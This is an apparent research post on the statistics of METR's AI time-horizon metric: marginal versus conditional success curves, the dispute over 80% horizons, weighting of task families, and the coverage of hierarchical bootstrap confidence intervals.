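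An exact relation connects the flattening to the intraclass correlation of runs, ρ. If x rises slightly, each task's probability p rises in proportion to p(1 − p), which is the variance between runs of that task. The log-odds of the average success rate p̄ therefore rise by the average of p(1 − p) divided by p̄(1 − p̄), the share of the total variance that lies between runs of the same task. That share is 1 − ρ, so at any given length

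marginal slope = (1 − ρ) × conditional slope

provided the random effects have the same distribution at all lengths. With normal effects, ρ changes along the curve, so the marginal curve is not exactly logistic. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews an alternative, the bridge distribution, for which ρ is constant and the marginal curve is exactly logistic.

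For GPT-5, whose runs have a ρ of about 0.67 near its horizon, the conditional curve must be about three times as steep as the marginal one. At METR's average slope, GPT-5's marginal 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes, while its 80% horizon on a typical task would be about 80 minutes. A typical task is one where all four random effects are zero, including v, the agent's own luck with the particular task. Setting only the shared task effect to zero gives a shallower conditional curve and a shorter horizon. Unlike the marginal 80% horizon, the conditional one therefore depends on which random effects the analyst includes.

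### Which question each horizon answers

Someone who knows only that a task is one hour long needs the marginal curve, which in the example gives the agent a 73% chance of success, not 80%. The conditional curve is useful to someone who has inspected the task and judged it typical for its length.

A marginal success rate of 80% doesn't show whether rerunning a failed task would help. Rerunning would help if the agent had an 80% chance on every task, but not if it always solved eight tasks in ten and always failed the other two.

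Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon on the marginal curve, which gives the agent's success rate averaged over tasks drawn from the task distribution. The horizon is the human time at which this average equals the chosen level. Their second model estimates family and task effects, so they average over both before reading off a horizon, using the variance for a new task from a new family. Setting the effects to zero instead is a known mistake in medical statistics, where it makes predictions for patients at new hospitals too extreme.

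### The dispute over METR's 80% horizons

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR made a version of this mistake. Tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty for agents. Moss fits a Bayesian model to METR's data with a random effect for each task's difficulty, and estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's regression has no term for this variation, so Moss reasons that its horizons describe a task of typical difficulty. A horizon averaged over all tasks is much shorter, and Moss concludes that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long.

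The table gives the 80% horizons in the post and its comments. The last column is a separate calculation that starts from METR's 50% horizon and Moss's typical 80% horizon, and averages over normally distributed difficulty with the spread Moss reports.

| Agent | METR | Moss, typical task | Moss, marginal | Marginal, from Moss's spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 21 min | 0.8 min | about 11 min |
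| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 min | 110 min | 5 min | about 55 min |

Moss is right that the two kinds of horizon differ and that the marginal one matters for most practical purposes, but wrong that a regression without a term for difficulty treats every task as typical. METR fits each agent's curve to that agent's results on all the tasks, so the points near one hour already include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. This variation flattens the fitted curve, which therefore estimates the marginal curve without explicit averaging.

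Pavlou and colleagues tested this in simulations. They generated about 32,500 patients in 100 medical centres, drew 20 centres and 1,000 patients at a time to fit their models, and predicted outcomes at the other 80 centres. They measured accuracy with the calibration slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated predictions and lower when predictions are too extreme. With the strongest clustering they tried, a σ of about 1.2, the results were:

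| Method | Calibration slope |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, ignoring clusters | 0.96 |
| Random effects model, effects set to zero | 0.79 |
| Random effects model, averaged over the effects | 0.98 |
| Random effects model, rescaled with the attenuation formula | 0.96 |

Ignoring the clusters gave nearly the same predictions as modelling them and averaging correctly over their effects. Only modelling the clusters and then setting their effects to zero gave poor predictions. METR's standard fit ignores the clusters, although its family weights change which average over tasks it estimates.

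A METR researcher made the same point in the comments under Moss's post, writing that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition and cannot compute the typical one. Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March 2026 note, agreed, adding that a model with random effects does need the explicit averaging, but that in a model without them the shape of the curve reflects the variation. Moss replied that the statement about METR computing the typical horizon "is wrong". However, he doubted that a fit could capture the marginal horizon without integrating over random effects, and suggested that METR's figure was "something else entirely". The updated post still contains the original claim.

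Moss's remaining doubt has some basis, because METR's curve has only two parameters. In a January 2026 note, METR acknowledges that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, since an agent that improves on very hard tasks gets a shallower curve, which can lower its 80% horizon. If the true marginal curve isn't logistic, the fitted one is a compromise across all task lengths.

The size of this error can be checked with methods that assume no particular curve. METR fitted Claude Opus 4.6's results by local regression, which pools easy and hard tasks of similar length. METR's published figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by local regression and 70 minutes by the standard fit, or about 55 and 51 minutes without the public tasks. Moss's marginal 80% horizon for the best agents of late 2025 was about 6 minutes, roughly a tenth of these values. Local regression smooths over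 a wide range of lengths, so it could hide a local dip, but it could hardly hide a tenfold error.

Moss's own estimate of the spread in difficulty also points to a marginal horizon near METR's (see the last column of the earlier table), so something else in the model must account for most of the gap. One candidate is the steepness parameter, which Moss lets vary between tasks. Barry noted that the average has to include this variation too. If a quarter of tasks had almost no steepness, the agent's chance of success on them would stay near 50% at every length, and it would need 90% on the others to average 80%. Moss does not break down the marginal figure, so this explanation is a guess.

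Barry's Bayesian model, which also averages over difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents. Barry attributed the difference to the timing errors that Moss's variance includes, but even Moss's full spread doesn't produce a horizon of 0.8 minutes.

The errors that METR has identified in its 80% horizons mostly make them too short. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent agents by up to 100%. Errors in human times also make the fitted curve flatter than the marginal curve for true task lengths, because they place results at the wrong task length. METR roughly guesses that correcting for errors in human times would raise 80% horizons by 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

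Moss thinks the 80% horizons will depend heavily on prior assumptions until someone models the human times in full. Korenblit, a data science student, later built such a model from METR's individual timings. The differences between people attempting the same task had heavier tails than the usual log-normal distribution allows, and were skewed towards very long times.

### When the 50% horizon moves too

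Moss writes that the typical and marginal definitions agree exactly at 50%. This is true if the random effects are symmetric, because easy and hard tasks then cancel at the horizon, but not if the effects are skewed.

Suppose one task in five is impossible, perhaps because the scoring program is broken. To succeed on half of all tasks, the agent with a 4-hour horizon must succeed on 62.5% of the other tasks, which it does only at lengths up to 2 hours 24 minutes. It has no marginal 80% horizon, because its overall success rate can't exceed 80% at any length. If instead one task in five has a leaked solution and the agent always passes it, the 50% horizon rises to 6 hours 40 minutes. GPT-5's results near its horizon look fairly symmetric, so skew may matter less there than at other lengths.

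Errors in human times can also shift the 50% horizon of the strongest agents, because their horizons lie among the longest recorded task times, which are disproportionately likely to be overestimates. METR estimated the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added further random error to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 simulated datasets at each level of added error, and extended the trend back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a slope shared by all agents, the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The extrapolation is uncertain, since adding as much error as the data already contain changed the horizon by anywhere from 0 to +150%. A simpler correction, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

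Excluding failed human attempts introduces an error in the other direction. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, so it ignores people who spent hours on a task and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that including those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

A task family that dominates some range of lengths can also shift the fitted curve. Family effects cancel in an average over many families, but not where one or two supply most of the tasks. Suppose half the tasks at every length that influences an agent's horizon come from one family, and the agent's log-odds are 1.2 higher on that family than on the rest. At a slope of 0.87 per natural-log unit of task length, its estimated 50% horizon is twice what it would be without that family. Adding tasks from the same family would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it. Such errors would average out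 over many hypothetical suites, so statisticians count them as variance, but METR's published curves come from a single suite.

An error in log-odds shifts the log of the horizon by that error divided by the slope β, so horizons are least stable where the curve is shallow. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time. Their models change the 50% horizons of several agents in this range so much that some fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

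Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same sensitivity at the long end. Its 50% horizon fell 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, after the removal of only 34 public tasks: 1 of the 66 atomic actions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench problems. METR traced the drop by comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 hadn't fully solved.

| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
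|---|---|---|
| A local research question (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
| The second level of symbolic regression (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: fast inference for code contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

On the four RE-Bench problems in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 97%, while its fitted curve predicts about 56% for an eight-hour task. Excluding the public tasks lowers that prediction to about 48%. This drop of 8 percentage points moves the horizon by almost five hours because the agent's curve is shallow, with a slope of about 0.6 per natural-log unit.

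METR regards these scores as legitimate rather than the result of leaked solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the agent had memorised the RE-Bench material, and the agent also does unusually well on other optimisation problems. If so, the 12-hour and 7-hour horizons come from two slightly different selections of long tasks, and neither is a correction of the other. Both lie well inside the agent's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

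## Weighting task families by size

Removing a task from the suite amounts to giving it a weight of zero in the fit. METR also adjusts the weights of the tasks it keeps, according to the size of their families. For a family of n tasks, there are three common schemes:

| Scheme | Weight of each task | Weight of the whole family | Whole family if n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal task weights | 1 | n | 16 |
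| Square-root weights (METR) | 1/√n | √n | 4 |
| Equal family weights | 1/n | 1 | 1 |

Kwa and colleagues explain that results within a family are correlated, and that they down-weight large families for the sake of diversity. These are separate reasons. Diversity affects which average the success curve should describe, while correlation affects how precisely a limited number of tasks can estimate that average.

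### Which average the curve describes

Suppose a suite has 32 two-hour tasks. Sixteen belong to one family, and an agent succeeds on them 25% of the time. The other 16 each belong to a separate family, and the agent succeeds on them 75% of the time.

| Scheme | Weight of the large family | Weight of the 16 single tasks | Average success | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal task weights | 16 | 16 | 50% | 2 hours |
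| Square-root weights | 4 | 16 | 65% | about 4 hours |
| Equal family weights | 1 | 16 | 72% | about 6 hours |

The last column assumes the curve passes through the average at two hours and has METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling. The agent's results are the same in every row. It has a 50% chance of succeeding on a task drawn at random from the 32, and a 72% chance if one first draws a family at random and then a task from it. The chance is 65% if one draws families with probabilities proportional to √n.

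Nguyen and Fithian describe choosing weights as choosing which prediction problems to average over. The same choice arises in experiments that assign whole clusters, such as schools, to a treatment. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) treats the average effect per cluster and the average weighted by cluster size as separate quantities, each with its own estimator. A teaching method that works only in small schools may have a large average effect per school but a very small one per pupil.

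The schemes divide the weight among the three parts of METR's current suite as follows, assuming that the atomic actions still form five families and that families within each part are about equal in size.

| Part of the suite | Tasks | Families | Equal task weights | Square-root weights | Equal family weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic actions | 66 | 5 | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| HCAST | 157 | 69 | 69% | 82% | 87% |
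| RE-Bench | 5 | 5 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

METR counts n over the whole family, regardless of how long its tasks are. A two-hour level of a 16-level puzzle therefore gets a quarter the weight of a stand-alone two-hour task, even if the other 15 levels take only a few minutes and barely affect a two-hour horizon. To stop a family from dominating the curve at a particular length, METR could instead count only the family's tasks of similar length.

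### When family size is related to difficulty

In the example, the schemes disagree because the large family is also the hard one. Statisticians call this informative cluster size. In a standard illustration from dentistry, people with gum disease tend to have lost teeth, so averaging over all teeth makes a population's gums look healthier than averaging over people.

Elaine Hoffman, Pranab Sen and Clarice Weinberg proposed a remedy in 2001, which they called within-cluster resampling. Applied to METR's suite, it would work like this:

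1. Draw one task at random from each of the 79 families.
2. Fit the success curve to those 79 tasks, which are independent if the families are.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) bases a rank comparison on the same resampling procedure. In 2003, John Williamson, Somnath Datta and Glen Satten showed that, in large samples, a single weighted fit gives the same answer as resampling. Each task gets a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, because it has a 1/n chance of being drawn to represent that family.

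*On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) sets out what the fits with equal task weights and with equal family weights estimate. Let S be the agent's success rate on a task drawn at random from a random family, with all tasks of one length for simplicity. Equal family weights estimate E(S), the expected value of S. Equal task weights estimate E(nS)/E(n). The difference between them is

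E(nS)/E(n) − E(S) = Cov(n, S)/E(n)

which is zero if family size and success are uncorrelated. In the example it is −22 percentage points. For METR's weights, √n replaces n in the formula, and the difference from equal family weights is −7 points.

The weighting schemes give different answers on any one suite. If family size and difficulty are unrelated, the differences are due to chance and shrink as families are added, but if size and difficulty are related, a gap remains however many families the suite has. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) gives an example in which clusters have one size if their effect is below average and another if it is above. Similarly, if every family harder than average has six tasks, every easier one has two, and family difficulty is normally distributed, the average task is 0.40 standard deviations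 harder than the average family. With METR's weights, the gap is 0.21 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of difficulty has the same effect as doubling the task length, equal family weights would give a 50% horizon about 1.3 times as long as equal task weights, and about 1.16 times as long as METR's weights.

There are reasons to expect family size to be related to difficulty in METR's suite. A puzzle with adjustable settings is easy to turn into many levels, whereas an eight-hour research problem takes a long time to build and usually stands alone. Symbolic regression, which has several levels, is among the tasks that Kwa and colleagues found hardest for their length. The RE-Bench problems are all single-task families, and Claude Opus 4.6 does far better on them than its curve predicts. The shortest tasks also belong to the largest families, but this isn't a problem by itself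 because the regression already accounts for length. The relation matters only if family size is still related to difficulty among tasks of equal length.

An analyst can look for such a relation by fitting the curve under several weighting schemes. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (2025) recommends this check but doesn't offer a formal test. In its example trial, the weighted and unweighted estimates of the treatment effect ranged from 0.033 to 0.040, a small gap compared with their 95% intervals. Comparing the gap with the intervals is lenient, however, because both estimates come from the same data and much of their error cancels in the difference. A gap can be too large to be chance even when the two intervals overlap almost completely. For time horizons, the better check is to refit the curve under both schemes on each resampled dataset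 and see how much the ratio of the two horizons varies.

### The most precise weights

When family size is uninformative, every scheme estimates the same average, so the analyst is free to choose the most precise one. Suppose each task's success rate has variance σ², and any two tasks in a family have a correlation of ρ. The average over a family of n tasks then has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The most precise combination of independent averages weights each by the inverse of its variance. Dividing a family's weight equally among its n tasks gives each a weight proportional to

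1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect. If ρ is 0, every task gets a weight of 1, so weighting tasks equally is best. If ρ is 1, each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/n, so weighting families equally is best.

METR's 1/√n is best when (n − 1)ρ = √n − 1. Since n − 1 = (√n − 1)(√n + 1), this means

ρ = 1/(√n + 1)

For a family of 4 the correlation would have to be 0.33, for 16 it would have to be 0.20, and for the 231 Django issues in SWE-bench Verified it would have to be 0.06. No single correlation makes 1/√n the best weight for families of every size. With a fixed ρ, the best total weight of a family never exceeds 1/ρ, while √n keeps growing. At the running example's correlation of 0.31 between success rates, METR's weights are close to the best for small families but too high for large ones:

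| Family size | Best total weight at ρ = 0.31 | METR's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Unequal weights also have a cost, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed as an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 32 tasks in the earlier example, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 32 with equal task weights, 23.5 with METR's weights and 18 with equal family weights. The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, so it includes the precision lost by down-weighting the large family but not the precision gained by reducing the influence of correlated tasks. The next table accounts for both effects and shows how many independent tasks the 32 are equivalent to at different correlations within the large family, assuming that family size is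 uninformative.

| Correlation ρ | Equal task weights | Square-root weights | Equal family weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 23.5 | 18.0 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Equal task weights do badly at even a moderate correlation, because one family gets half the total weight. METR's weights are within 10% of the best at correlations of 0.2 and 0.5, and never fall short by more than about 27%. This is useful because the correlation is so uncertain. As it rises from about 0.04 to 0.56, the interval calculated earlier, the best weight for a task in a family of four falls from 0.89 to 0.37, a range that includes METR's weight of 0.5.

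The derivation also assumes that success rates have the same variance everywhere, that the correlation is the same in families of all sizes, and that the aim is to estimate an average. Its weights are wrong for estimating the slope. In a family with one half-hour task and one two-hour task, the slope depends on the difference between their results. A family-wide advantage largely cancels in that difference, so its variance is 1 − ρ times what it would be for two unrelated tasks. At a correlation of 0.31, the pair should get about 1.4 times the weight of an unrelated pair at the same lengths, but METR's scheme gives it 0.7 times. A model with family random effects handles both the average and the slope, since it limits each family's influence on the curve's position and uses differences within families for the slope.

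A very large family can also make standard errors unreliable. If one family holds much of the data, the estimate's error depends heavily on that family and may not be normally distributed, even in a large sample. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) therefore recommends weights of 1/n in linear regression as one remedy.

In SWE-bench Verified, 231 of the 500 issues (46%) come from Django. Django's share of the total weight falls to 24% under the square-root weights that Kwa and colleagues used, and to 8% under equal family weights. But equal family weights give the single issue from Flask, another web framework, as much weight as all 231 Django issues combined. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is only 73 issues under equal family weights, compared with 343 under square-root weights.

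### How much the choice changes METR's horizons

METR reports in its March 2026 research note that leaving out the family weights changes time horizons by less than 10%. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues varied the weights together with the penalty on the slope and recalculated when agents would reach a one-month horizon. They also tried weights of 1/n. They concluded that their results were largely robust, but they mainly tested the trend, which would stay the same even if a different weighting scheme doubled every horizon.

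METR's study of other domains shows a larger apparent effect, but it changed the slope as well as the weights. METR estimated each agent's horizon by matching its predicted and observed average success rates, without family weights and with the slope fixed at 0.6. This is equivalent to an unweighted logistic fit with a fixed slope. The estimates were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two, and METR attributed most of the gap to the missing weights. However, using the same slope for all agents was enough to lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%, so the fixed slope may explain more of the gap than METR thought. The March 2026 test is better evidence about the weights because it changed only those, though it used the newer suite.

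The effect is small partly because recent agents succeed on nearly all of the atomic actions, the largest group of big families. The weights halve these tasks' share of the total, but this hardly matters for those agents. METR found that dropping all 66 tasks also changes horizons by less than 10%. Most other families are small, and a task still has a weight of 0.71 in a family of two and 0.58 in a family of three.

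For tasks near an agent's horizon, the effect of weighting on the average success rate is

weighted average − unweighted average = r × c × s

where r is the correlation between a task's weight and the agent's success on it, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and s is the standard deviation of success rates. With mostly small families and a few large ones, c is about 0.36. In the running example, s is about 0.4. At METR's average slope, a 10% change in the horizon corresponds to about 2 percentage points of success, so r would have to be about 0.14. Among 60 unrelated tasks, chance alone produces correlations of about that size. METR's result is therefore what one would expect if family size had little to do with difficulty in its suite.

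Changing the family boundaries could have a larger effect. The five RE-Bench problems now have a total weight of 5. If METR merged them into one family, their total weight would fall by 55%, to √5, or about 2.2. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours with the public tasks and just over 7 hours without them. Interpolating between these values suggests that the merger would lower its horizon to about 9 hours. With weights of 1/n, the merger would reduce the total weight to 1 and the horizon to about 8 hours. These horizon estimates are rough because a task's influence on a logistic fit isn't exactly proportional to its weight.

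The merger matters so much because these tasks are close to the agent's horizon, its results on them are all well above the curve, and the suite has few other tasks of that length. For an agent with a ten-minute horizon, merging the same five problems would change almost nothing. Splitting a family increases its total weight, which would rise from 3 to 9 under METR's scheme if nine levels of a puzzle became nine families. An agent that failed all nine levels would then have a somewhat shorter horizon, provided the levels were close to that horizon in length.

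### The case for and against 1/√n

METR has given no derivation of the square-root weighting. Nguyen and Fithian call it "heuristic" and describe it as an intermediate between weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally. It does limit how much the results depend on the designers' arbitrary choices of how many variants to write and where to draw the boundaries between families.

| Change to the suite | Equal task weights | Square-root weights | Equal family weights |
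|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants of a puzzle become 16 | total weight × 4 | × 2 | × 1 |
| METR splits a family of 16 into 16 families | × 1 | × 4 | × 16 |

If every task has equal weight, a designer can increase a puzzle's influence by adding near-copies of it. Giving every family equal weight prevents this, but the results then depend heavily on which tasks are judged similar enough to share a family, and METR's definition of a family is loose. Square-root weights are moderately sensitive to both near-copies and grouping decisions, and they give fairly precise estimates over a wide range of correlations, as the earlier table shows.

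The main objection is that the resulting average describes an agent's performance on families drawn with probabilities proportional to √n, which isn't a population of practical interest. If family size is informative, the curve describes a mixture that depends on the suite's design, so adding variants to an existing family changes the quantity METR is estimating as well as the estimate. When METR replaced its suite in January 2026, part of the change in each agent's horizon may have come from a change in that quantity.

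This objection also applies, in a weaker form, to the alternatives. Equal task weights and equal family weights are clearly defined only in relation to METR's list of tasks, which is not a random sample of anybody's work. A more useful target would need outside information, such as how software engineers divide their time between kinds of work. Each task's weight would be its category's share of real work divided by that category's share of the suite. If machine-learning tasks made up 30% of a suite but 5% of the work, this weighting would reduce the effective sample size by about 23% under Kish's formula. That loss may be acceptable for a horizon that describes actual work, but the categories and their shares would be matters of judgement.

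Nguyen and Fithian's second model replaces the weights with family random effects, which solve the precision problem but don't settle which average to estimate. The estimated variance between families determines how much each family counts, but the model assumes that a family's difficulty is unrelated to its size. If they are related, the model's average lies between the task average and the family average, at a point that depends on the estimated variances.

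Nguyen and Fithian compare models by scoring their predictions under all three schemes. The choice of scheme changed only one result: separate slopes beat a shared slope on the score for the 50% horizon when all tasks counted equally. METR could similarly publish horizon estimates from equal task weights and equal family weights alongside its own, which would take two more fits per agent.

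## The hierarchical bootstrap and the coverage of its intervals

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by the bootstrap, introduced by Bradley Efron in 1979. The bootstrap treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population they came from. A computer draws many new datasets from them at random, fits the success curve to each, and records how much the horizons vary. With clustered data, the width of the interval depends on whether the computer draws single runs or whole families of tasks. Drawing single runs captures only chance differences between attempts, so the computer has to draw whole families to capture how the horizon would vary with a different set of tasks.

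### METR's procedure

For one agent, METR proceeds as follows.

1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each of these, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family has.
3. For each of these tasks, draw runs with replacement, as many as the agent made.
4. Recompute the family weights for the new dataset.
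5. Fit the logistic curve and read off the horizon.
6. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the horizons as the ends of the interval.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions, enough to keep the simulation error at each end of an interval to about 3% of a standard error. In January 2026, METR estimated that the whole analysis takes around 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for these intervals. The analysis resamples separately for each agent, which is fine for one agent's interval but not for comparing two agents.

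A resample contains about 50 different families on average, and each family is missing from 37% of resamples. Together, the five RE-Bench problems, each its own family, appear five times on average and between one and ten times in the middle 95% of resamples. Since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon depends heavily on these problems, much of the width of its interval must come from variation in how often they appear.

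### How wide the published intervals are

METR said in March 2026 that its intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate. They are wider for the strongest agents, especially at the upper end.

| Agent and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original suite | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |
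| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

One of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote in METR's January note that they had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width of Opus 4.6's interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, and has warned there since then that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1. Kinniment and colleagues have since moved to a newer set of tasks, so these widths apply to the older suites.

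The upper end of the interval stretches because a strong agent's horizon is extrapolated from shorter tasks, and underestimating the slope shifts the horizon more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the data fix an agent's success rate at 90% on one-hour tasks but leave the slope uncertain. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the curve reaches 50% at 12.7 hours. If the slope is a quarter steeper, the horizon falls to 7.6 hours (−40%). If it is a quarter shallower, the horizon rises to 29.5 hours (+133%). No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so a resample contains no tasks long enough to keep a shallow curve from putting the horizon at 60 hours.

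METR did not think the 20-hour upper end for Claude Opus 4.5 reflected the agent's real ability. It based that judgement on other benchmarks and on experience of working with the agent. A bootstrap can't use such information, but a Bayesian analysis could include it in a prior.

A percentile interval follows the skew of the resampled horizons. An interval of plus or minus two standard errors in hours would often extend below zero for an agent like Opus 4.6. Percentiles also give the same interval whether one measures horizons in hours or in doublings. But they don't guarantee correct coverage when the estimate is skewed. If resampled horizons tend to lie above the original estimate, and the original estimate tends to lie above the truth for the same reason, the percentile interval is too high. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentiles for this kind of bias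 and for skewness. It takes modest extra computation, but its corrections are themselves estimates and become unreliable with few families.

### Resampling runs, tasks or families

The running example, with 80 families, three tasks per family and eight runs per task, shows how much the choice of resampling unit matters. The true standard error of the average success rate is 3.3 percentage points. The next table gives the average standard error from each kind of bootstrap and the approximate coverage of its 95% intervals for the agent's average success over all families of this kind.

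| What the computer draws | Variance | Standard error (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | 0.000046 | 0.7 | 31% |
| Runs from a single pool of 1,920 | 0.000130 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Tasks, each with all its runs | 0.000673 | 2.6 | 88% |
| Families, each with all its tasks and runs | 0.001080 | 3.3 | just under 95% |
| Families, then tasks | 0.001393 | 3.7 | 97% |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 0.001438 | 3.8 | 97% |

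The 0.7 points from drawing runs within each task reflect only the variation expected from repeating the same tasks. Drawing tasks without regard to family comes much closer but is still off, because it treats three crosswords as unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues also ran separate bootstraps of tasks and of runs, but only to compare the sources of error in a forecast.

Intervals based on pooled runs still appear in careful work. Nguyen and Fithian use families as the unit when they compare models, but one of their plots shows success rates by task length with error bars that treat every run as independent. In the running example, such bars would be about a third of the correct length. The plot mainly shows the shape of the curves, and no horizon depends on the bars.

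### Why three levels overstate the variance

METR's method errs in the other direction, by counting some of the variation more than once. A family's observed average already reflects chance variation in its tasks and in the agent's runs on them, so these averages vary more than the true family effects do. Resampling whole families therefore reproduces the variation from families, tasks and runs. Resampling tasks within each family adds task and run variation a second time, and resampling runs within each task adds run variation a third time.

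With F families, M tasks per family and T runs per task, the expected variance from drawing whole families is

(F − 1)/F × [V(family)/F + V(task)/(FM) + V(run)/(FMT)]

The bracket is the true variance, and the factor in front is 79/80 in the example. Drawing tasks within each family adds

(M − 1)/M × [V(task) + V(run)/T]/(FM)

Here V(task) + V(run)/T is the variance of one task's observed success rate around its family's true average. The factor (M − 1)/M appears because a resample varies around the family's observed average, which the tasks themselves determine. Drawing runs adds

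(T − 1)/T × V(run)/(FMT)

In the example, the three amounts are 0.001080, 0.000313 and 0.000046. Their total, 0.001438, is 31% larger than the true variance of 0.001094, so the interval is about 15% too wide.

The excess depends on family size: it is about 15% for families of two or three tasks and 5% for families of 20, where the variation between tasks mostly averages out. For single-task families it is 3%, because resampling a family's only task always returns that task, so only the run stage adds variance. The excess would be much larger if tasks and families hardly differed. If all the variance lay between runs, a three-level bootstrap would nearly triple the variance and make the interval about 70% too wide.

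The same argument applies approximately to a fitted curve, with each family's influence on the coefficients in place of its average. But the task stage can do more harm to the slope. Suppose a family has one half-hour task and one eight-hour task, both easier than expected. In the real data, their effects on the slope largely cancel. When the bootstrap draws two tasks from this family with replacement, it draws the same task twice half the time. This makes the curve steeper or shallower in a way that no suite containing the whole family would.

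Statisticians have long known about this overcounting. In their 1997 textbook, Anthony Davison and David Hinkley compared the two ways of resampling two-level data and found that leaving clusters intact matches the true variation more closely. Shiquan Ren and colleagues extended the result to more levels in 2010 and recommended sampling with replacement only at the highest level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for AI evaluations that follows this advice, computing clustered intervals by drawing whole clusters. METR could do the same by omitting steps 2 and 3, which would also simplify the code.

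### A family that appears twice

The fourth step, recomputing the weights, involves an implicit choice about how to count a family drawn twice in a resample, and this choice matters as much as the overcounting. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so the family's total weight is √n. If the two copies count as separate families, each task keeps its weight and the total doubles to 2√n. If they count as one family of 2n tasks, each task's weight falls to 1/√(2n), and the total rises by only 41%, to √(2n).

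When a resample draws the same family more than once, the copies should count as separate families. A second copy stands for a different family that happened to produce the same results, and a suite containing both families would give each its full weight. Merging the copies makes the resamples too similar. The number of times a family appears, k, roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and merging makes the family's influence proportional to √k instead of k. The variance relative to the squared mean is 0.67 for √k, compared with 1 for k, so with whole-family resampling, merging would make the interval about 18% too narrow. Under equal family weights, the interval would be 24% too narrow, because a merged family would have the same total weight however often it appeared.

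METR has changed how it handles these weights at least once. According to an issue from METR's code repository, the hierarchical bootstrap "does not reweight runs". The paper by Kwa and colleagues includes this issue because METR used it to compare maintainers, contractors and agents. By March 2026, according to METR's note, the bootstrap recomputed the weights for every sample.

The missing step may have been harmless. As long as each family keeps its number of tasks, leaving the weights alone gives exactly the same result as counting copies separately. Recomputing them does harm if the code counts all tasks with the same family name, because that merges the copies. METR's note doesn't specify which rule applies. In the running example, the three-level bootstrap would have these errors:

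| Rule for repeated families | Families of three tasks | Families of one task |
|---|---|---|
| Count copies as separate families | 15% too wide | 3% too wide |
| Merge copies into one larger family | 1% too wide | 14% too narrow |

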